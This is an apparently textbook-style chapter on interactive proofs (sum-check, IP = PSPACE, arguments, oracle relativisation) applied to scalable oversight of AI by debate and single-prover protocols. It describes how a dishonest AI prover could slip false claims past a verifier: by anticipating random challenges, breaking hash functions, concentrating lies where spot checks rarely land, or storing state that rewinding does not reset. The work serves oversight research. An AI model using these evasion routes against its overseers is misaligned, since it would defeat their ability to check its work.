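For problems with short witnesses, a superpolynomial gap exists in the worst case if and only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the search-to-decision reduction makes the gap for every such problem polynomial. Proving that a superpolynomial gap exists would therefore settle P versus NP.

An unconditional result needs harder problems and a stronger kind of proof. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved such a result for the class NEXP in *Non-deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991). NEXP is the exponential version of NP, and its witnesses can be exponentially long. For example, a short program might list the 2¹⁰⁰ clauses of a formula, and the question is whether any assignment satisfies them all. Such an assignment would be too long for anyone to read or check.

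Babai and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check every "yes" answer in NEXP if it can toss coins and question two provers who cannot communicate with each other. The provers may have unlimited computing power and agree on a strategy beforehand. The class of problems that such proofs can handle is called MIP, so the theorem is written MIP = NEXP.

Questioning two provers separately prevents either from changing its story. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. With two, the verifier can ask the first prover all her questions, then pick one at random and put it to the second, who does not know what else she asked. If the first prover's answers to 100 questions do not come from one fixed story that both provers share, she catches the inconsistency with probability at least 1/100. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that she has missed it every time is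 at most about 1 in 23,000. The 1/100 bound holds in each round whatever happened earlier, even if the provers talk between rounds, so the rounds need not be independent.

The verifier still has to check an exponentially long proof with few questions. The provers therefore encode it as the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a few random checks can expose a false proof.

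NEXP provably contains problems outside P. So with the help of two provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check "yes" answers to some problems that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Babai and colleagues point out that proving the same for a single prover would require proving that P ≠ PSPACE.

### The verifier's coins

The comparison is not quite fair, because the verifier uses random bits and the algorithms that define P do not. The class BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with random bits can solve with a small chance of error. If BPP equalled NEXP, the verifier could solve every problem in NEXP without the provers. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Babai and colleagues cite an oracle relative to which they are equal, so no relativising argument can separate them.

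One way to separate them would be to show that some problem in NEXP needs circuits of superpolynomial size, since polynomial-size circuits can do everything that BPP can. According to *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025), even this remains unproven. Still, equality would be very surprising. If some problem solvable in 2^O(n) steps needs exponential-size circuits, as many theorists believe, then BPP = P and the gap follows. Under weaker assumptions, *BPP Has Subexponential Time Simulations Unless EXPTIME Has Publishable Proofs* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues) shows that deterministic algorithms can imitate randomised ones in less than exponential time, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

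The provers are a bigger obstacle for oversight than the coins. If honest provers could do their part in polynomial time with no more information than the verifier has, she could run them herself. A proof system that takes her beyond BPP therefore needs provers that do infeasible work or have information she lacks, such as the factors of a number. Polynomial-time provers without such information can save her at most a polynomial amount of work.

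### Counting questions

Gaps are much easier to prove by counting questions to an oracle than by counting steps of computation. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, at most one pair of them conflicts, and the only way to check a pair is to ask a lawyer, who acts as the oracle. Confirming a conflict that someone points out takes one question, but finding it can take 499,500, one for each pair, since any pair not yet asked about might be the one that conflicts. Choosing pairs at random does not help much, because asking about half of them finds the conflict only half the time. This argument holds however fast computers become and whether or not P = NP.

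To solve k separate problems in this setting with a total error of at most ε, one can solve each with an error of at most ε/k. *A strong direct sum theorem for distributional query complexity* (2024) proves that this is essentially optimal, so both the number of questions and the chance of error have to grow.

The count suits oversight because human answers are often the scarcest resource. A judge working alone must read all of a million bits to tell whether the number of ones is odd, but with a debate she can decide after reading about 25, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which the debaters' work is polynomial in the input size and the number of questions to the human oracle grows more slowly than the input.

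It would be hard to prove that a debate about a particular problem in NP requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, because this would imply that every circuit for the problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n. Some problems, such as factoring, have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. According to *Random Permutations in Computational Complexity* (2025), it is still open whether P contains all such problems when every algorithm can consult an oracle that gives random answers.

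These results assume that no one can look inside the oracle. A model that reads the contract could skip most pairs of clauses because they have nothing to do with each other. A model trained on thousands of the lawyer's past verdicts might predict her next one without asking her. The figure of 499,500 questions is proved for a generator with no information about how she judges, but developers train their models to learn how she judges.

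## Interactive proofs with a single prover

The verifier in Babai, Fortnow and Lund's theorem needs two provers who cannot communicate during questioning. Someone checking a model's answer may have only that model to question. But even a single prover can convince a weak verifier of claims that have no known short written proof, provided the verifier can use coin tosses to ask questions the prover cannot predict.

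### Telling two networks apart

Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and the relabelling is a short proof that they are. A network of six points linked in a single ring is not isomorphic to one whose six points form two separate triangles, although both have six links. This is easy to see in networks this small, but for large ones, nobody knows a kind of short written proof that always shows two networks are not isomorphic.

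A conversation can establish it:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the network she started from.

If the networks are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover is right only half the time. Such a prover has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised this protocol and noted in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) that no efficient proofs of non-isomorphism were known before.

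The verifier must keep her coin flip secret until the prover has answered. A prover who saw it could name the right network every time, even if the two were isomorphic. A record of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else, because the verifier knows her coin flips and could have written it alone.

If the verifier tossed no coins, the conversation would add nothing, because the prover could predict all her questions and write out the full exchange in advance as an ordinary witness. According to the MIT lecture notes *zero-knowledge interactive proofs*, such a verifier can check only problems in NP. Randomness without conversation doesn't seem to help much either, since many theorists suspect that a verifier who receives one message and then tosses coins is also limited to NP.

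Some protocols let the prover see each of the verifier's coin tosses, but only after the toss. As Aaronson notes, the same problems surprisingly have interactive proofs either way, although the network protocol itself would fail if the prover saw the coins.

### Completeness and soundness

Let L be the set of inputs for which the answer is "yes", such as all pairs of non-isomorphic networks. An interactive proof for L is a protocol for a randomised verifier V who runs in time polynomial in the length of the input x and meets two conditions:

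- Completeness: if x is in L, there is a prover P with Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 2/3.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, every prover P* has Pr[V accepts x after talking to P*] ≤ 1/3.

The class IP contains every language L that has an interactive proof. In the network protocol, an honest prover always convinces the verifier. A dishonest prover succeeds half the time in one round, which is too often for soundness, but only a quarter of the time over two rounds.

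Both conditions hold for every input, and the only randomness comes from the verifier's coin flips. Repeating the protocol therefore reduces the probability of error, as it does for Freivalds' test.

The exact thresholds do not matter much. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), in which neural networks learn to play both prover and verifier, requires only that the verifier's rates of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones add up to less than 1. A verifier who ignored the prover and accepted each claim with probability q would have error rates of 1 − q and q, which add up to exactly 1.

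Completeness requires only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, while soundness limits every prover's chance of convincing it of a false one. A rejection therefore doesn't show that a claim is false, since a weak prover can fail to prove a true one.

### Checking a sum

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over all 0/1 inputs without adding them up herself. Take

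g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁·x₂ + x₃

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The product x₁·x₂ equals 1 for two of the eight inputs and x₃ equals 1 for four of them, so the sum is 6.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 6. It then sends a polynomial in one variable, X, which replaces x₁, after adding up over the possible values of x₂ and x₃:

g₁(X) = 2X + 2

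The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 4 = 6, as claimed. She does not yet know whether g₁ is the right polynomial, so she tests it at a random number between 0 and 100, say 10. Since g₁(10) = 22, the prover must now show that the four values of g(10, x₂, x₃) add up to 22, whereas the original claim was about a sum of eight terms.

The prover repeats the procedure for x₂ and sends g₂(X) = 20X + 1. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 1 + 21 = 22 and picks another random number, say 7. The value g₂(7) is 141, or 40 modulo 101. The prover then sends g₃(X) = X + 70. The verifier checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 70 + 71 = 141, which is also 40 modulo 101, and picks 50. The value g₃(50) is 120, or 19 modulo 101.

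No variables are left to sum over, so she evaluates g once herself. She gets g(10, 7, 50) = 70 + 50 = 120, which also leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 101, so she accepts.

### A prover that lies

Now suppose that the prover claims a sum of 7. The values of the correct polynomial, 2X + 2, at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the prover has to send a wrong polynomial whose values add up to 7, such as 3X + 2. The table shows what happens when the verifier picks the same random numbers as before.

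| Round | Correct polynomial | Polynomial sent | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Random number | Correct value there | Prover's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 2 | 3X + 2 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 2 | 20X + 1 | 30X + 1 | 32 | 7 | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | X + 70 | 71X + 70 | 9 | 50 | 19 | 85 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but each time it has to defend a new false claim. At the end the verifier computes g(10, 7, 50) = 19, compares it with 85 and rejects.

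The prover escapes only if a random number falls where its polynomial agrees with the correct one. For example, 3X + 2 and 2X + 2 are both 2 at X = 0. If the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the prover would have had a true claim to defend and could have answered honestly from then on. Two different straight lines modulo a prime agree at no more than one of the 101 possible numbers, so the chance of escape is at most 1/101 in each round. Over three rounds it is at most

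1/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 3/101, or about 2.97 per cent.

The best possible cheating prover comes very close to this bound. It can choose where its line crosses the correct one and succeeds if the verifier picks that number, so its chance of success is 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94 per cent.

The order of the messages matters because a prover that knew in advance that the verifier would pick 10 could hide its lie by sending 87X + 61. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 209, which is 7 modulo 101, as required, and the value at 10 is 931, which is 22 modulo 101, the correct value.

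For a general polynomial, Katz's *ZK Proofs* bounds the chance of successful cheating by the sum of the degrees in each variable, divided by the number of possible random values. With a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 101, the bound for this example would be about 1 in 10¹⁸.

The verifier could have added the eight terms more easily herself. But a sum over v variables has 2ᵛ terms, and she can check it in v rounds with only one evaluation of g.

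### From sums to PSPACE

Sums like this can count the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. The method, called arithmetisation, replaces each logical operation with arithmetic that gives the same results for 0 (false) and 1 (true):

- "a and b" becomes ab
- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab

For instance, the client's clause (x ∨ ¬y) becomes 1 − y + xy, which is 0 only when x is 0 and y is 1. The product of all the clause polynomials equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other one. Its sum over all 0/1 inputs is 2 for the client's original formula, and 0 once she requires the second and third guarantees together.

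A prover can therefore show that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving that the sum is 0. For a formula with n variables, the prime must be larger than 2ⁿ so that a nonzero count of satisfying assignments cannot be a multiple of it. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three variables each, the verifier receives about 1,400 numbers of 31 digits each over 100 rounds, and a false claim passes with probability about 1 in 10²⁷.

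To reach all of PSPACE, the protocol has to handle games as well as counts. In the game on the client's formula, the first player wins if there is a value of x such that for both values of y there is a value of z that makes the formula true. Arithmetisation turns "there is" into "or" and "for both" into multiplication. Each multiplication can double the polynomial's degree, so after many turns the prover's messages would become too long to read. Extra rounds between the turns can prevent this by replacing high powers of a variable with the variable itself, which works because x² and x are equal when x is 0 or 1.

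In the late 1980s, most theorists expected IP to be only slightly larger than NP. That changed in December 1989. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a Boston University handout, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol for counting problems on 13 December, and Adi Shamir announced IP = PSPACE on 26 December.

The equality also limits what a single prover can do, since every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. To solve such a problem, a computer with polynomial memory can treat the conversation as a game in which the prover picks the messages most likely to make the verifier accept, and work out the prover's best chance of success one line of play at a time, as it would for the game on formulas.

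The theorem means that a weak verifier can check an answer to any PSPACE problem without trusting the prover. In Aaronson's example, an alien with unlimited computing power could prove to us in a short conversation that it knew how to play perfect chess on boards of any size, as long as games had to end within a polynomial number of moves. We would be convinced without being able to play any better ourselves.

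### Provers that can do the work

No real AI could do what the alien does. In the example with 100 variables, a prover that computed its messages by direct addition would have to add about 2¹⁰⁰ terms, which is infeasible. Even an AI that knew the formula was unsatisfiable might be unable to finish the proof.

The definition of an interactive proof allows both honest and dishonest provers unlimited computing power. This is a sensible precaution for soundness, because nobody knows how capable a dishonest model might be. But completeness is only useful if the honest prover needs no more computing power than a real model has, because we can't oversee a model with proofs it can't produce.

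Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that the honest prover in the earlier protocols still needs more than polynomial time even for problems that a computer can solve quickly with very little memory. Cryptographers often avoid this by giving the prover a secret, such as the factors of a number, but that works only if the prover helped to create the problem. A client who asks a model to run a calculation on her own data gives it no such secret.

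In a result first presented in 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues require the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to run much faster. Theorists call such a proof doubly efficient. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power. With a polynomial-time prover, the gain is at most polynomial, but it can still be large. If the input has n = 1,000,000 bits and the computation takes n³ steps, a verifier running a billion steps a second would need about 32 years to do the computation. Checking it in n·(log₂ n)³ steps would take about eight seconds.

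Their protocol works best for computations that many processors could share. It represents the computation as a circuit with S gates arranged in d layers, where each gate reads only from the layer before. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S, where n is the input length. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion additions and multiplications, but they fit into 11 layers, one for the products and ten to add them up in pairs. Freivalds' test checks matrix products faster, but this protocol covers every shallow circuit with a sufficiently regular layout.

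The protocol works from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. The values in each layer define a polynomial. Suppose a layer has two gates, with values 3 and 8. The line 5X + 3 takes those values at X = 0 and X = 1. If the prover changes the 8 to a 9, the line becomes 6X + 3, which differs from the original everywhere except at X = 0. With more gates the polynomial has more variables, but one wrong gate still changes it at almost every point.

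The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a sum that depends on the gates in the layer before and their connections. A sum-check therefore reduces a claim about one point in a layer to claims about two points in the layer before. A short exchange then merges these into one claim. After d layers, the verifier has a single claim about the input, which she can check herself. In the earlier example of a million-gate circuit, Bob had to find Alice's wrong gate and show it to the judge. Here nobody has to, because checking a random point on the polynomial will almost certainly expose the error.

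The savings disappear if the circuit is deep. A simulation of a million steps, each depending on the one before, has at least a million layers when written as a circuit in the obvious way. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives a protocol for such computations if they run in polynomial time and their memory is at most a small power of the input length. The honest prover again runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. The number of rounds is constant, whereas in the layered protocol it grows with the depth.

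The verifier's running time limits how much memory the problem can require. A verifier who runs for t steps can exchange at most t bits with the prover, and a computer can evaluate every possible conversation of that length using roughly t² bits of memory. So a verifier who runs in almost linear time cannot check a problem that needs n³ bits of memory, whatever protocol she uses.

### Proofs and arguments

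A verifier can get past this limit if she assumes that dishonest provers also have limited computing power. An argument is a protocol with the same completeness condition as an interactive proof, but its soundness condition covers only dishonest provers that run in polynomial time.

Joe Kilian designed an argument for every problem in NP. The prover encodes its proof so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen places. The encoded proof is too long to send, so the prover sends a short hash of it. The verifier then names the places to read, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the hash. To change the proof after seeing the verifier's choices, the prover would need two different texts with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ tries to find such a pair.

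The table compares the four kinds of protocol. The prover's time for Kilian's argument assumes that it already has a witness.

| Protocol | What it covers | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's | Polynomial memory | Exponential | Polynomial | Every prover |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Shallow circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | Almost linear | Every prover |
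| Reingold and colleagues | Polynomial time, little memory | Polynomial | Almost linear | Every prover |
| Kilian's | NP | Polynomial | Almost linear | Polynomial-time provers |

Arguments suit delegated computing, where someone pays or asks others to run a calculation on their machines. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of volunteers who use their home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing without searching it, and the organisers would gain little from volunteers if they had to repeat every search. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the development from sum-check and the layered protocol to today's short non-interactive arguments. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, these are already in wide practical use.

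An argument gives overseers a weaker guarantee than a proof because it relies on limits to the model's abilities. If a model found a practical way to break the hash function, it could get false claims accepted as true. But breaking a well-studied hash function is a far more specific task than misleading a human judge, and cryptographers have tried hard to break such functions.

### The need for an explicit circuit

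All these protocols require the computation to be written out as an explicit program or circuit. In the sum-check example, the verifier had to evaluate g at 10, 7 and 50, although the original question concerned only zeros and ones. She could do this because she had a formula for g. A black box that accepts only zeros and ones has no value at 10, so arithmetisation cannot handle a circuit that contains such a box. No other technique can avoid this limit for every black box. Aaronson recounts that before the theorem was proved, Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof.

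A fast verifier also needs a short description of the circuit, since reading billions of gates would take as long as evaluating them. A rule such as "gate i takes its inputs from gates 2i and 2i + 1 in the layer before" is enough. For a circuit with no such pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier study it in advance and keep a short summary. This preparation takes about as long as running the circuit, and the verifier can use the summary only once, because reusing it would let the prover cheat.

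A neural network is an explicit circuit, so these methods could in principle prove that a particular model produced a particular output. But neural networks use rounded decimal numbers, while sum-check needs exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately right. The larger the prover's error is relative to the verifier's tolerance, the less likely the verifier is to accept the claim.

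The client would learn from such a proof that the model she chose wrote her supply contract. Proving the contract fair would require a circuit that decides whether a contract is fair, and nobody knows how to write one.

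## When the computation depends on human judgement

A program can judge whether a contract is fair without a definition of fairness if it can ask a lawyer. It might split the contract into passages, ask her whether each one is acceptable, and combine her verdicts by a fixed rule. Every step except her verdicts is then explicit. Ideally, a single prover could convince a verifier of what the program would output, with the verifier asking the lawyer only a few of the questions.

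### The lawyer as an oracle

Formally, the lawyer in this model is an oracle, a fixed function O that takes any string of bits and returns one bit. The string might encode a passage, and the bit might be 1 if the passage is acceptable. Because O is fixed, its answer to a question never depends on earlier questions. The prover and the verifier can both query O.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also counts physical experiments, such as a toxicity test on a candidate drug, as oracles. Theorists treat a large database, such as the web, as an oracle for a more practical reason. Anyone can read any entry, but a circuit containing all of them would be too big to work with, so each lookup counts as one question.

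A theorem relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle all the parties share. For example, NP contains P relative to every oracle, because the checker can work out the answer itself, querying the oracle as needed. Baker, Gill and Solovay introduced the idea to explain why P versus NP is so difficult. P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, so no relativising argument can settle the question.

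### Why sum-check fails

The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because sum-check needs values at numbers such as 10 and 7, for which the lawyer has no verdict. Calculating such a value from the verdicts she can give requires every one of them.

Suppose the program asks the lawyer about two optional guarantees, a and b, and she accepts every combination except both together. The polynomial 1 − ab matches all four of her verdicts. At a = 10 and b = 7 it equals −69, or 32 modulo 101. But the verifier can write down 1 − ab only if she already has all four verdicts. Without them, she would have to compute the value modulo 101 as

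54·O(0,0) − 63·O(0,1) − 60·O(1,0) + 70·O(1,1)

Every verdict has a nonzero weight, so changing any one changes the result. With 100 optional guarantees, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

A similar example shows why protocols that avoid polynomials cannot work for every oracle either. Suppose the prover claims that the lawyer would accept all 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the contract. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, who asks the lawyer at most a million questions, say. There must be some version that she asks about with probability at most 10⁶/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Now suppose the lawyer would reject only that version. The claim is false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages an honest one would send if it were true. The verifier almost never asks the one question that would expose the lie, so she accepts the false claim about as often as she would accept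 the true one.

A computer with modest memory could go through the versions one at a time, so this problem is in PSPACE relative to the oracle. The oracle that Fortnow and Sipser constructed in the 1980s therefore separates IP from PSPACE.

IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 even when the oracle is random rather than specially designed. A random oracle's answer to each query is set by a coin toss and stays the same if the query is repeated. Chang and colleagues published the proof in 1994. Bennett and Gill had conjectured that natural complexity classes are related in the same way with a random oracle as without one. Since IP and PSPACE are equal without an oracle, Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, describe IP = PSPACE as a crippling blow to this conjecture. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via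 Rewinding* states that MIP = NEXP does not relativise either, and lists a 1994 paper by Fortnow among those that rule out efficient verification for arbitrary computations with an oracle. But debate still captures exactly PSPACE relative to every oracle, provided the judge can read the whole debate.

### Must a useful theorem relativise?

Researchers at AISI argued in June 2025 that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the aim of finding such a result led researchers to move from single provers to debate.

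1. Whether an AI's work is good often depends on human judgement.
2. We can put questions to people, but we cannot write their judgement out as a circuit or evaluate it at 10.
3. So a protocol that has to look inside the judge will not work with a human judge.

AISI's researchers offered this as a rule of thumb and made an exception for tasks with a stronger verifier than a person. Another reason, given in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

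The second step is true of the lawyer but not of a model of the lawyer. Developers already train neural networks to predict people's ratings, and a prover could in principle prove what such a network outputs for a given contract. But that would only prove what the network predicts the lawyer would say, and the prediction may well be wrong when the contract has a well-hidden loophole.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. A protocol for human judges only has to work with black boxes that behave like people, whereas a relativising theorem has to hold for every black box, including random ones. Chiesa and colleagues describe a hard case as a table in which each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test and each entry is an independent coin toss. The claim is that some molecule passes every test. Because the entries are independent, a molecule's results are no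 guide to those of similar molecules. In real tests, similar molecules often give similar results. Likewise, a lawyer who rejects a clause on page 12 will probably reject the same clause on page 90. So a theorem's failure to relativise is a good reason to doubt that it applies to human judges, but it does not prove that the protocol would fail with them.

Relativising is not enough either. A theorem that holds for every oracle may not hold for a real lawyer, because an oracle is a fixed function and she may answer the same question differently when she is tired or when someone rewords it.

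### No saving in general

The 1994 results allow the prover unlimited computing power. Overseers also need to know whether a verifier can save work on a computation that the prover can feasibly carry out. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that in general the verifier cannot. An argument is succinct if checking the computation takes the verifier much less work than running it, and the ROM is the random oracle model. The theorem holds for any amount of conversation between prover and verifier, even if the protocol only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

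*How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition that if the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Suppose a program passes a contract only if a lawyer accepts all 10,000 of its passages, and she would reject one of them. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the lawyer had accepted that passage. If the verifier asks her about 100 passages chosen at random, the chance of catching the lie is 1 per cent. To catch it half the time, the verifier has to ask her about 5,000 of them.

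Cryptography does not help here, because a hash can stop the prover from changing its record of the lawyer's answers but cannot show that the original record was true. A rival debater could point out the bad passage.

### Spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* gets around the impossibility result by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers to its oracle queries are wrong. An answer is wrong if it differs from the one the oracle would give to that query, even if the program made the query only because of an earlier wrong answer.

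Suppose a program passes a contract if the lawyer finds at least 80 per cent of its 10,000 passages clearly written. She would approve 79 per cent of the passages in a particular contract. A prover who wants the contract to pass must misreport at least 100 of her verdicts, or 1 per cent of them. The simplest protocol then works like this:

1. The prover runs the program, records every question to the lawyer with her answer, and sends the verifier a short hash of the record.
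2. Using Kilian's argument, the prover shows that it has a record matching the hash, and that a program given those answers would ask those questions and produce the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the lawyer.

The second step involves no oracle, because the answers are now part of the prover's data and everything else is an ordinary circuit. The third step tests whether the answers are genuine. With ε = 1 per cent, the verifier makes 200 checks, and the chance that they all miss the false entries is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. With 1,000 checks, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. These chances would be the same for a contract with ten million passages.

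Because this protocol relies on a hash, it is an argument, meaning that it is sound only against provers that cannot break the hash. To make a version that is sound against every prover, the paper uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. She can reject records that are far from every valid one, but a record with a few errors may pass.

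Such proofs normally assume that the record already exists and that the verifier can read it. Here she has to ask the prover for each entry, and the prover can lie in two ways. It can give a false answer, which she catches by asking the lawyer. It can also change the question, for example by replacing an unclear passage with a clear one that the lawyer really would approve. If all the questions depend only on the contract, Goldwasser and colleagues' layered protocol can prove that the questions are the right ones.

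### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A program may choose later questions based on earlier answers. For example, if the lawyer says that the definition on page 12 is unusual, the program might ask how it affects the schedule on page 180. To confirm that this was the right second question, the verifier needs the first answer, which is in the prover's record.

The obvious approach of working backwards, with one proximity proof for each level of questions, leaves the prover too much freedom. Each proof shows only that some record close to the true one would justify the later questions. There may be many such records, and the prover can choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier wants. The final output is robust, but the choice of the next question might not be, so one altered answer on the first level could change many questions on the second.

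In the paper's solution, the prover sends a checksum of each level at the start. Suppose the true answers on one level are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the proximity proof could miss one error. The prover could then defend any of six records, the true one or one of the five that differ from it in a single answer. The checksum could be the number of ones and the sum of their positions.

| Record | Number of ones | Sum of their positions |
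|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3 | 8 |
| First answer changed | 2 | 7 |
| Second answer changed | 4 | 10 |
| Third answer changed | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth answer changed | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth answer changed | 4 | 13 |

No two of the six records have the same checksum, so once the prover has sent a checksum, it can defend only one record. That record may still contain an error, but the number of errors is too small to change the robust output. The actual protocol uses error-correcting codes to handle many errors at once, and the checksums get longer as the number of possible errors grows.

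### One question to a polynomial

The paper's other restriction is on the oracle instead of the computation. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough, even when the output depends on every answer.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and a program queries it on 3 and then 5. The polynomial G(z) = 2z + 3 encodes the queries, since G(0) = 3 and G(1) = 5. The polynomial F(z) = (2z + 3)² = 4z² + 12z + 9 encodes the correct answers, 9 and 25. A prover could claim that the second answer is 26 by using 4z² + 13z + 9 instead.

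The prover first commits to both polynomials with a cryptographic method that fixes them and lets it reveal their values at single points later. It also proves that the program produces the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10. The prover has to reveal G(10) = 23 and the answer polynomial's value at 10, which is 34 modulo 101. The verifier asks the oracle for the square of 23, gets 24 instead of 34, and rejects.

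Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two of the 101 possible numbers, so this lie rarely succeeds. With a million questions to an oracle of degree 30 and about 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, the chance that such a lie succeeds is about 1 in 10³¹.

The table gives the number of questions the verifier asks in each of the paper's four protocols, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ, and d is the number of levels of questions.

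| What the protocol covers | Questions to the oracle | Sound against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computations with all questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | Every prover |
| Robust computations with d levels of questions | σd/ε | Every prover |
| Robust computations with any pattern of questions | 1/ε | Polynomial-time provers |
| Any polynomial-size computation with a low-degree oracle | 1 | Polynomial-time provers |

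The first two protocols save more of the lawyer's time than of the verifier's. Part of the verifier's running time grows in proportion to the product of ε, the number of oracle questions and the depth of the circuit. With a million questions, ε = 1 per cent and a depth of 100, that product is a million, as large as the number of questions.

### Rewinding and signatures

The follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduces the verifier's work by using her control of the computer that runs the prover. She saves the prover's state after it has prepared its record, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover doesn't remember the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. It therefore answers as if the record were fixed, and the verifier needs neither a hash nor a checksum.

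After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier asks roughly 1/ε questions, and her running time no longer depends on the circuit's size or depth. The protocol is sound against any prover she can fully rewind, however powerful, but not against one that can store information somewhere she does not reset. The paper also argues that relying on cryptography may be unwise. It cites results discovered by AI, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis if correct.

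Chiesa and colleagues get round the impossibility result by having the lawyer digitally sign every answer. Anyone can check a signature with an explicit algorithm, so the prover can use an ordinary argument to show that it has a signed answer to every question. This works for every computation with an oracle and doesn't require a robust computation or an honest opponent. It does assume secure hash functions and a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe. The prover can also hide the contract from the verifier. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures this privacy is impossible in general, both in debate and with one prover.

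Signatures reduce the verifier's work but not the lawyer's. She has to answer every question the program sends her and sign each answer, and the prover cannot replace her signed answers with predictions.

### What each approach assumes

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which is truthful. It calls the need for a truthful model particularly worrying, because meeting it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* adds that oversight matters most when we do not know whether we can trust any model. Defenders of debate can reply that nobody has to identify an honest model in advance, because they hope training both models to win will make honesty the best strategy, but that also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

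The single-prover protocols replace these assumptions with others that are also hard to meet. The motivating example in *How to Avoid Debate* is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. The computation in this example is not robust, because one bad passage changes the output. The impossibility result applies to cases of this kind.

The paper suggests using redundancy to make the computation more robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose 11 lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, giving 110,000 answers. Six false answers about one passage can still change the output, so ε is at most 5/110,000. The verifier would then need 44,000 spot checks, more than four times the number of answers needed to ask one lawyer about every passage. Majority votes on single passages correct lawyers' occasional mistakes, but they do not stop a prover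 from concentrating its lies on one passage. The paper leaves open how to turn redundancy into a formal model.

Even the 80 per cent rule is robust only for contracts that are not close to the threshold, and the verifier cannot tell which those are without the lawyer's verdicts. For a simple count like this one, she can require a margin. If the prover shows that 81 per cent of the passages are recorded as clear, and at most 1 per cent of the recorded verdicts are false, then at least 80 per cent really are clear. More complicated computations may have no such margin.

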